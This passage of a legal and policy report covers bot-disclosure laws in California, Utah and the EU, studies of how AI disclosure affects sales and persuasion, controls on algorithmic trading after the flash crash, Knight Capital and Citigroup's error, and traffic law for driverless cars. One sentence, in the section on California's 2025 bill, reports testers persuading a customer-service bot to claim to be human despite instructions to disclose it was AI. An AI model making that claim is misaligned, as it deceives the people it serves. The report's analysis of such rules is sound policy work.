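No American statute clearly required Comet to identify itself to Amazon's servers as a program. People who talk to machines have more protection, though how much depends on where they live. California has banned some undisclosed bots since July 2019. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies that build conversational AI systems to make them tell people that they are AI.

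### California's bot law

California's Senate Bill 1001, *Bots* (2018), defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". Casey and Lemley thought this definition far too broad, but the law's prohibition is narrow. It applies only to someone who uses a bot with the intent to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, and to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote.

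Suppose a furniture shop's website has a chatbot called Emma, with a photograph of a woman and no mention of software. If Emma truthfully tells a customer that a sofa costs $900, the shop has probably not broken the law, because it has deceived the customer only about what Emma is. If Emma adds that she has the same sofa at home, the content of the message is false too, but the shop might still escape liability if the chatbot invented the remark and nobody at the shop knew.

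The shop can avoid the problem by disclosing that Emma is a bot. The disclosure must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people Emma talks to.

The law's prohibition applies to bots on any public-facing site or app, however small. The law defines an "online platform" as a site or app with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but uses the term only in a clause that exempts platforms' service providers, such as web hosts, from any duty. The prohibition doesn't apply to ordinary telephone calls, for which California has an older and stricter rule. A live person must introduce a recorded message, ask for consent to play it, and say if the voice is artificial.

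SB 1001 sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Prosecutors could probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. No prosecutor appears to have brought a case based on SB 1001 in more than seven years. The intent requirement may be part of the reason, since a prosecutor would need evidence of what the bot's user meant to do.

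The California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), a bill to rewrite SB 1001, would have required bots to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) gave an example of the behaviour the bill was meant to stop. In a mock call from a dermatology office, testers easily persuaded a customer service bot to claim to be human, although it was instructed to disclose that it was AI. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) still described SB 1001 in its original terms in June 2026.

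### The people behind the bots

An early version of California's SB 1001, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), would have required platforms to let users report undisclosed bots, to respond quickly to those reports, and to send regular figures to the attorney general. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that people would use the reporting system against opponents, and that someone wrongly reported as a bot might have to reveal their identity to prove they were human. Legislators removed the platform duties before passing the bill.

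The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that to enforce a disclosure rule against an anonymous account, an official may have to find out who runs it. An employee who criticises a local company under a false name has good reason to fear being identified, whether or not she automates her posts. American courts take anonymity seriously, and in 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets.

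The usual reply is that commercial disclosure is a light burden. Since a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, American courts have generally let governments require businesses to state plain facts about their services, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Emma's owner would have to add one short, true sentence, which wouldn't reveal the owner's identity because customers already know whose shop it is.

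This reply seems right for sales, but it doesn't cover the part of SB 1001 about votes. Political speech gets stronger protection than advertising, and political speakers more often need anonymity. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the *Houston Law Review*, concludes that the whole law would probably survive a challenge, but suggests that legislators could reduce the risk by widening the commercial part instead of expressly targeting politics. The comment also points out that a challenger who claims free-speech rights in a bot's posts may have to admit controlling the bot, which could help prove intent to mislead.

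### State laws that don't depend on intent

Utah chose a different trigger for disclosure in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. A business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly and unambiguously asks. Members of regulated occupations, such as health professionals, must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk interactions. Requiring disclosure only on request puts almost no burden on businesses, but it helps least the people who are completely convinced they are talking to a human, since they have no reason to ask.

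California's newer laws depend on how the machine would appear to a reasonable person. Its companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is not human if it would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was. The law excludes bots used only for customer service.

Under a law signed on 28 September 2026, a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). It must also disclose what the chatbot is if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Hospitals are exempt when they communicate about care or billing.

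If Emma's shop were that large, her name and photograph would probably be enough to require disclosure, whatever the shop intended. A smaller shop would still be subject only to SB 1001.

The 2026 law also requires companies to offer access to a person. During business hours, if a customer asks for a person, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes, or give her an appointment within one business day. Without this access, a customer who learns that she is talking to a machine gains very little. The committee cited a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, though people may be less patient when they are actually on hold.

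### The provider's duty in the EU

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act puts the duty on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. If Emma's shop bought her from a software company, that company would normally owe the duty, but if the shop built her itself, the shop would be the provider.

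The EU AI Act's duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act shortly before that date, in a regulation separate from its unfinished data protection changes. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved the regulation on 29 June, with a new deadline of 2 December for transparency measures on AI-generated content. The new deadline was only for adding machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that it did not delay the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

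The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception for obvious machines to cases that leave an average member of the likely audience "almost no doubt" that they are dealing with one. A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, but a website's helpdesk chatbot does not, because people may take its replies for a human's. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. The provider can't satisfy the duty with a line in the terms and conditions, or by calling the system an "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is a machine whenever someone asks, which is the trigger in Utah's law.

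Under the guidelines, a company can't avoid the duty to disclose merely by having an employee who could step in. The duty no longer applies if an employee properly reviews the AI's draft and sends it as the customer's main contact. Regulators may therefore face disputes over whether a reviewer's role is only token, as Uber did with its drivers.

National authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. Anyone can complain to these authorities.

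### When an agent contacts a stranger

None of California's chatbot laws would require an AI agent to say that it is a machine when it phones a restaurant to book a table. SB 1001 covers online accounts, and the newer laws cover companion chatbots and large companies' customer service. The agent would have to disclose that it is a machine if the restaurant were in France and an employee answered. The European Commission says in its guidelines that agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for.

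The company that provides the agent owes this duty, not the diner, because Article 50(1) applies to providers. The AI Act also exempts people from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal. A provider often can't predict whom its agent will contact, so under the guidelines it should build the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. If the restaurant's booking software took the call with no human involved, there would be nobody to inform.

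Naming the diner goes beyond the text of Article 50(1), which requires only that people know they are interacting with AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could reject this part. The Commission reasons that people should know who has delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for its actions. That is persuasive when the agent commits someone to a purchase, but much less so when a man has his agent ring a clinic to ask the price of a test for a sexually transmitted infection. He could make that call without giving his name, and so could a friend calling for him. The guidelines, read literally, would require his agent to identify him, a version of the unmasking problem that Californians argued about in 2018.

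### What disclosure does to the listener

In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues measured how much disclosure can reduce sales. Their field experiment randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly scripted sales call from either a person or a chatbot. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

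This result means that about four in five of the undisclosed chatbot's sales depended on customers not knowing a fact they cared about, and a seller isn't normally entitled to such sales. A seller could argue that disclosure makes people turn down offers for no good reason, since the disclosed chatbot was as competent as the undisclosed one, and some customers probably did miss a product that would have suited them. The size of the loss in sales also suggests that few companies will disclose voluntarily if their competitors don't, which is a good reason to make the duty compulsory.

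The loss was smaller when the chatbot disclosed its identity later in the call, or when the customer had used AI before. The EU rule stops companies from delaying disclosure to reduce the loss, because people must be informed by the time of the first interaction, but Utah's rule mostly doesn't. Since many more people now use AI, the loss may have shrunk since 2019, though measuring the change would take a new field experiment.

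Disclosure seems to affect political persuasion much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds.

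The evidence for disclosure is therefore weakest in politics, where the free-speech objection is strongest. But calling the AI an "expert" in the experiment may have made it more credible, and reading one message isn't the same as talking to a chatbot for half an hour.

Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-generated replies to their accounts of emotional experiences. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. Disclosure may therefore make a companion chatbot less comforting. A lonely user might accept less comfort in exchange for knowing that she is confiding in a machine, but she can't make that choice if the operator hides this from her.

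None of these experiments tested bots posing as crowds of people, which were a large part of the concern about bots when California passed its law. According to *I Smell a Bot*, bots sent the FCC hundreds of thousands of comments on its net neutrality rules, backing positions that had relatively little public support. A label might not make any single comment less persuasive, but officials who saw it would know not to count each comment as a separate person's view.

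## Controls on algorithmic trading

Buyers and sellers on a stock exchange seldom learn who or what is on the other side of a trade, although people who chat with a company's bot increasingly have a right to know what it is. Financial regulators worry more about speed, because a faulty trading program can lose hundreds of millions of dollars before its owner works out what is wrong. The United States and the EU both require automatic checks. The American checks mostly apply to every order a broker sends to market, including those a person types, whereas the EU has a separate set of rules for algorithms.

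### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5% or 6% in a few minutes, then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. Staff from both investigated the fall and released their joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

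The staff traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index:

1. At 2:32 p.m. an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, as protection against a further fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, and took no account of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them again, often to one another. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
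3. This trading raised the volume, so the asset manager's program sold faster, although there were few new buyers.
4. The fall spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically, and some shares traded for a penny.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the futures exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and then began to rise.

The program finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same firm had traded partly by hand and partly with algorithms that did account for price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

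CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on this one seller. It said the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is weak evidence, because the program's instructions would have kept it near 9% however much harm it did. But other factors certainly contributed to the crash. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, put the contracts' value at more than $4 billion but concluded that there was "no one culprit", pointing to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers by mid-afternoon. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

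A check for mistaken orders wouldn't have helped, because the asset manager intended to sell 75,000 contracts, but a minimum price in the program might have helped. The exchange's pause worked, and regulators soon introduced similar pauses for individual shares. These pauses depend on how far the price has moved, regardless of who is trading.

### The American market access rule

Only brokers and other members can send orders directly to an American stock exchange. By 2010 some brokers were letting customers trade under the broker's identifier without checking the orders, a practice known as naked access. The SEC proposed to end it that January, before the flash crash, and adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November. The rule covers brokers that trade for themselves as well as those that give customers access, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*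 (2010).

The text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011). A broker must have controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders
- stop orders that would break trading rules
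- send surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade

The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, apart from some regulatory checks that it may assign to a customer that is also a broker. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule is triggered by a connection to the market, so the same checks apply whether a person or a program enters the order. One American requirement does depend on automation, but it applies to people. Employees who design or significantly modify trading algorithms must register with FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which refers firms to this requirement in its guidance, *Market Access Rule*.

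### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, took each customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail how the router failed.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg, one of the router's functions, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a parent order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

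In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's internal systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent orders. Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so those servers ran Power Peg as well.

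A fault at Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some other investors paid too much or received too little, while others gained by chance.

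Two checks required by the market access rule should have stopped Knight's erroneous orders. The check for mistaken and duplicate orders should have been where orders left the router, so Knight could have compared outgoing child orders with incoming parent orders. Knight had controls at earlier points, but they couldn't catch an error that began inside the router. One control capped the price of child orders, but it didn't apply to these orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

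Knight also failed to enforce its capital limit. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its main risk monitor showed positions but not limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the router almost immediately.

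Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC found the violation "willful", which in securities law means only that Knight knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. A duty to have controls thus spares regulators from having to prove what a company knew about each act of its software. It is less clear that such penalties deter companies. The fault itself cost Knight about 38 times as much as the penalty, and the prospect of such a loss hadn't led it to connect the limit.

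### What the EU counts as algorithmic trading

In the EU, automation itself triggers some trading rules. Article 4(1)(39) of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only choose which exchange to send an order to, confirm orders or process completed trades.

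Having a trader approve each order doesn't exempt a firm from the rules on trading with "limited or no human intervention", according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators. If a program set the order's price, the trading is still algorithmic even though a trader approved it. Trading isn't algorithmic if the program only tells a trader about an opportunity and the trader then decides every parameter of the order.

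If a program recommends selling 10,000 shares at €25, the special rules don't apply when the trader considers the recommendation and types the order, but they do when the program fills in the order and the trader clicks "approve". Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a firm can avoid the rule by adding a reviewer who is genuinely involved. That is much harder under ESMA's test, so there is less reason to argue about how carefully the trader reviewed the order.

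Most professional trading now falls under the definition of algorithmic trading, so rules first written as special treatment for machines have become the usual rules in this market. ESMA describes trading without algorithms as an exception.

### The duties in Article 17 and RTS 6

Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms that trade algorithmically to have resilient systems with suitable limits, and to prevent erroneous orders and disorderly markets. Firms must tell their regulators that they trade this way, who can demand descriptions of their strategies, limits and controls. High-frequency firms must keep time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones. A firm whose algorithms act as market makers, continuously offering both to buy and to sell, must sign an agreement with the exchange to keep doing so for a specified part of the trading day.

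The details are in RTS 6, a regulation that has applied alongside the directive since January 2018. Its requirements cover algorithms from development to daily use.

**Testing.** Before using an algorithm or changing it materially, a firm must test it in an environment separate from live trading. The firm must check that the algorithm works properly with the exchange's systems and won't contribute to disorderly markets. It must show that its own systems could handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. When the firm releases the algorithm, it must set cautious limits on how much the algorithm can trade.

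**Pre-trade controls.** Article 15 requires price collars, which reject orders too far from the market price, and caps on each order's value and volume. It also limits the number of messages a firm can send to the exchange. A "repeated automated execution throttle" disables a strategy after a set number of trades, until a designated employee switches it back on.

The trader in charge of a trading algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the relevant event. ESMA doesn't regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the traders on that desk.

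The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so Knight would have needed to use one early in its 45-minute malfunction to limit its losses.

Each year the firm must review its algorithms, governance and continuity plans, and produce a validation report. Its risk managers write the report, internal auditors review it if the firm has them, and senior management approves it. ESMA expects this self-assessment to cover RTS 6 article by article.

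Firms must also identify their algorithms to regulators when they report completed trades. Each report has one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and another for the one responsible for executing it. The firm enters a code identifying that person or algorithm in each field. Each algorithm keeps its own code, so a regulator can follow it across days and exchanges. The firm is liable whether a person or an algorithm was responsible, so the code doesn't give the algorithm any legal standing. The codes do let regulators tell a program's decisions from a person's without having to infer the difference from how the decisions look, as Amazon had to do with shopping agents.

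### One order through the checks

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 200,000 shares that trade at €25, an order worth €5 million. The broker's algorithm will split it into 100 child orders of 2,000 shares. The broker has set these limits, which are invented for the example:

| Check | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | €10 million | The trader first types 2,000,000 shares by mistake. The system rejects the €50 million order |
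| Warning threshold | €4 million | The trader enters 200,000. A warning appears, and the trader has to retype the quantity to proceed |
| Price collar | 3% from the market price | A data feed fails and the algorithm offers 2,000 shares at €22. The system rejects the child order, because the lowest allowed price is €24.25 |
| Total for the parent order | 200,000 shares | The algorithm loses count and tries to send more child orders after selling all the shares. The system rejects them |
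| Execution throttle | 120 trades | If the running total also fails, the system disables the strategy after 20 excess trades |

In the last case, the broker would have sold 40,000 shares too many, worth about €1 million. A small broker could probably survive that error. A cap on each child order wouldn't have prevented it, because each excess order was for the usual 2,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the parent order, each child order and the running total. A spending limit for an AI agent would need a running total for the same reason.

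### Citigroup's error of 2 May 2022

Britain kept the EU's approach to algorithmic trading when it left the bloc, and its regulators applied their versions of the rules to a case that began with a trader's typing error. On a bank holiday morning, a trader at Citigroup's London arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. Each unit was an index worth thousands of dollars, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

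The trader checked one figure to confirm the order's size. Because a data feed had failed, the system calculated that figure by multiplying 58 million units by a default price of minus one, and displayed minus 58 million. The trader had expected 58 million and carried on.

A single pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks. The trader could dismiss them all at once without scrolling down, and did so. A final box showed the correct total for what remained, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", and the order went to an algorithm that would sell the shares in small pieces over the day.

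| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order as the trader entered it | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | $248 billion |
| The algorithm's system refused on arrival | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold before the trader cancelled the order | $1.4 billion |

The order ran from 8:56 to 9:10. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value, but Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended.

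The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of a whole basket of shares. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and the FCA found that it would have stopped the entire order in London. But the New York limit was $4 billion, which would still have allowed a basket more than sixty times the intended size. Another control suspended trading in a share after its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% to 15% early in the Covid pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since.

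The human monitors also failed. One team was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts the team should have received, and an e-mail about the rest went out 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Citigroup had also tested its systems separately, without checking how an order moved from one to the next.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA took into account that it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Germany's regulator, BaFin, fined Citigroup's German arm a further €12,975,000 (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The German company had outsourced its monitoring to London, but BaFin held that the company remained responsible for it (Markets Media, *German Regulator Fines Citi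 for Fat Finger Trades*, 2024).

The algorithm did what the trader had told it to, and the FCA found that it performed as the firm expected, so it would be odd to call this the algorithm's mistake. The rules on algorithmic trading applied because the trader's order fed into an algorithm, and they require the firm to stop bad instructions before they reach it.

### ESMA's briefing of February 2026

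Nordic markets fell sharply on the day of Citigroup's error, and ESMA followed up in 2024 by reviewing pre-trade controls across the EU. Most firms had such controls, but practices varied and were "not always robust". ESMA's briefing, published on 26 February 2026, is non-binding and mainly helps national regulators supervise firms consistently (ESMA, 2026).

The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which are compulsory, from soft blocks, which ESMA strongly recommends. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override is not a hard block, even if the firm calls it one. Traders must not get round a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. A soft block should require the trader to do something, such as entering the order again. Citigroup's pop-up, which a trader could dismiss with one click, would not meet this standard.

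ESMA takes the same view of outsourcing as BaFin. A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's agreement. A firm that lets clients send orders through its systems must apply its own controls to those orders, even if the clients have theirs. This resembles the American requirement of exclusive control, and it prevents a supplier, a broker and a client from each relying on the others to have checked.

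RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but ESMA applies it to AI systems. Firms may need to run new tests after retraining a machine-learning component. They also have to watch for small adjustments that each seem too minor to test but together change an algorithm's behaviour. If a conventional algorithm acts on signals from an AI model, the firm should take the model's risks into account when it sets its limits. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently list AI trading systems among its high-risk uses, so these financial rules matter more for such systems than the Act does.

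ESMA also expects algorithms to be explainable and firms to be able to say how AI affects their decisions. That will be hard for a firm that trades on the output of a large neural network. Hard blocks avoid this problem, because a €10 million cap stops an order to sell €50 million of shares even if nobody knows why the model generated it.

Firms that trade only by hand don't have to adopt the controls in RTS 6, but ESMA still expects them, under more general duties, to have some means of preventing mistaken orders. It calls adopting the full set of controls best practice even for these firms.

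### Regulation AT and the fight over source code

In November 2015 the CFTC, the US futures regulator, proposed a regime closer to the EU's, called Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required pre-trade controls at trading firms, the firms that clear their trades, and exchanges, and set standards for testing algorithms. Some firms trading for themselves would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

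The source code requirement drew the most opposition. It would have made firms keep their algorithms' code in a repository that the CFTC or the Justice Department could inspect without a subpoena. Trading firms said the code was their most valuable secret, and they feared that an official might take it to a competitor or that hackers might steal it from the government. They also objected to losing the chance to contest a demand before handing over the code.

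The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016 so that officials would need a subpoena or the commissioners' approval to see source code, and fewer firms would have to register. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo dissented, arguing that the approval process still gave firms too little protection. He took charge of the agency in January 2017, after the change of administration, and the CFTC never adopted the rule.

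The CFTC formally withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted a short set of principles instead that December. These require futures exchanges to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, impose pre-trade controls, and report serious disruptions. The principles cover orders that people enter by hand as well as automated ones, so the United States again regulated access to the market rather than algorithms.

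The firms had the better argument about source code. Code alone doesn't show what an algorithm did on a particular day, since that also depends on its settings and the market data it received. For a machine-learning system, the code may reveal very little, because most of the behaviour comes from training. The EU's combination of strategy descriptions, order records and algorithm codes is probably more useful to an investigator and discloses less confidential information. But the dispute also blocked the requirements on testing and controls at trading firms, which had little to do with source code.

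### Whether the controls work, and for whom

There are no good public figures on how often these controls prevent losses. Regulators issue public rulings and fines when controls fail, but when a control blocks an order, the firm usually corrects it without publicity. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers, and outsiders would learn more from anonymised totals of those counts than from the publicised failures.

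The cases suggest that automatic limits work better than warnings and human monitors. A five-second pause at the exchange helped end the fall in the E-mini, and Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of a mistaken order within moments. Senior staff at Knight saw the unwanted positions building when the market opened, but the router kept trading for about 45 minutes. Neither of Citigroup's monitoring teams raised the alarm before the trader cancelled the order.

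People can also undo an automatic control. In August 2013, a programming error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to American exchanges. Automatic blocks began to stop the orders, but an employee lifted the blocks, against the firm's policy. Goldman paid $7 million to settle the SEC's case in 2015. ESMA's insistence that traders can't override a hard block on their own seems justified.

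A common objection is that such rules favour large firms, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A firm with six employees needs a separate testing environment and someone independent to watch the traders, just as a bank does, but it has far fewer trades over which to spread the expense. RTS 6 lets firms take into account the "nature, scale and complexity" of their business, so a small firm may be able to test less, but it still needs a second person to watch the traders. It can trade through a larger broker's systems instead, but it must then pay the broker, accept its limits and perhaps trade more slowly.

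The objection is strongest against the paperwork. An annual report on every relevant article of RTS 6 is a burden for a small firm, and Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certification five months before the firm's failure, which suggests that paperwork can coexist with bad controls. The objection is much weaker against the limits. Citigroup had the missing block on the value of a whole basket in place eleven days after its error. Small firms also need such a limit more, because many of them could not absorb a $48 million loss as Citigroup could.

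## Traffic law for vehicles without a human driver

Most traffic laws hold a driver responsible for an offence, whereas a trading firm is responsible for its orders whether a person or a program placed them. An automated driving system (the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions) can break traffic rules with nobody at the wheel. Germany, Britain and California each assign the driver's legal responsibilities to a different party.

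### A ticket needs a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty robotaxi after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car was run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. According to *Driverless Car Makes Illegal U-Turn in Front of Calif. Police Officers*, the department said the officers couldn't write a ticket because their citation books have no box for a robot. They told Waymo about the error instead.

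The officers could have left a parking ticket on the same car. But according to Newsday, they could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, such as an illegal turn or running a red light. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a Los Angeles Times report, that this was because a citation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence.

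Other states had already avoided this problem. Since 2017, Texas traffic law has treated the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. Arizona also lets police cite the company.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads since July 2021, within operating areas that the authorities approve. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch it off or approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor doesn't drive and needn't watch the vehicle constantly.

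If a delivery van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line, a driverless vehicle may not decide by itself to cross it. The vehicle must stop somewhere safe, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge the suggestion. The supervisor then approves or refuses it.

This works for problems that the vehicle detects. If it drives through a red light because it didn't detect the light, it won't contact anyone, and the supervisor has probably done nothing wrong. The federal motor transport authority can still suspend or withdraw the vehicle's operating permit. Anyone the vehicle injures can claim from its keeper, who is liable without fault, like the keeper of an ordinary German car. If an automated system was driving, the cap on that liability is €10 million for deaths and injuries, twice the usual amount set by Parliament.

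The supervisor is therefore a weaker safeguard than the name suggests. Reviewers of automated decisions have a similar problem when they see only the files the software sends them.

### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than a human driver, responsible for how a self-driving vehicle drives. Before a vehicle may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must accept this responsibility. The company will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, and it must be of good repute and financially sound.

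A person who sits in the driving seat while the system drives is the "user-in-charge". She can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives, for example if it speeds or jumps a red light. She is still responsible for matters such as insurance and the vehicle's condition. She must also be fit to drive, because the vehicle may signal her to take over. If she ignores the signal, she loses her immunity when the warning period ends. A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so it needs a licensed operator.

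The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart, which designed the scheme, argued that people are bad at passively monitoring a machine that is usually right. The experiment in which radiologists accepted wrong suggestions supports this. Without the immunity, a company could sell a car that drives itself and leave the owner to take the blame for its mistakes.

If an authorised vehicle does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend the authorisation. A company that hides safety information from the government commits a crime, and the penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously hurt.

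The Act requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase borrowed from the offence of careless driving. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers alone.

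The main scheme, including the immunity, is not yet in force, and the government plans to start it in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus-like services, with pilots planned from spring 2026. Under a compensation rule that has applied since 2021, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

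### Test miles and the safety case in California

California regulates the company before its cars carry the public. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which it describes in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company that wants to run driverless cars goes through three stages:

1. It tests for 50,000 miles with a safety driver in the car.
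2. It tests for another 50,000 miles with no driver.
3. It applies for a deployment permit and submits a safety case.

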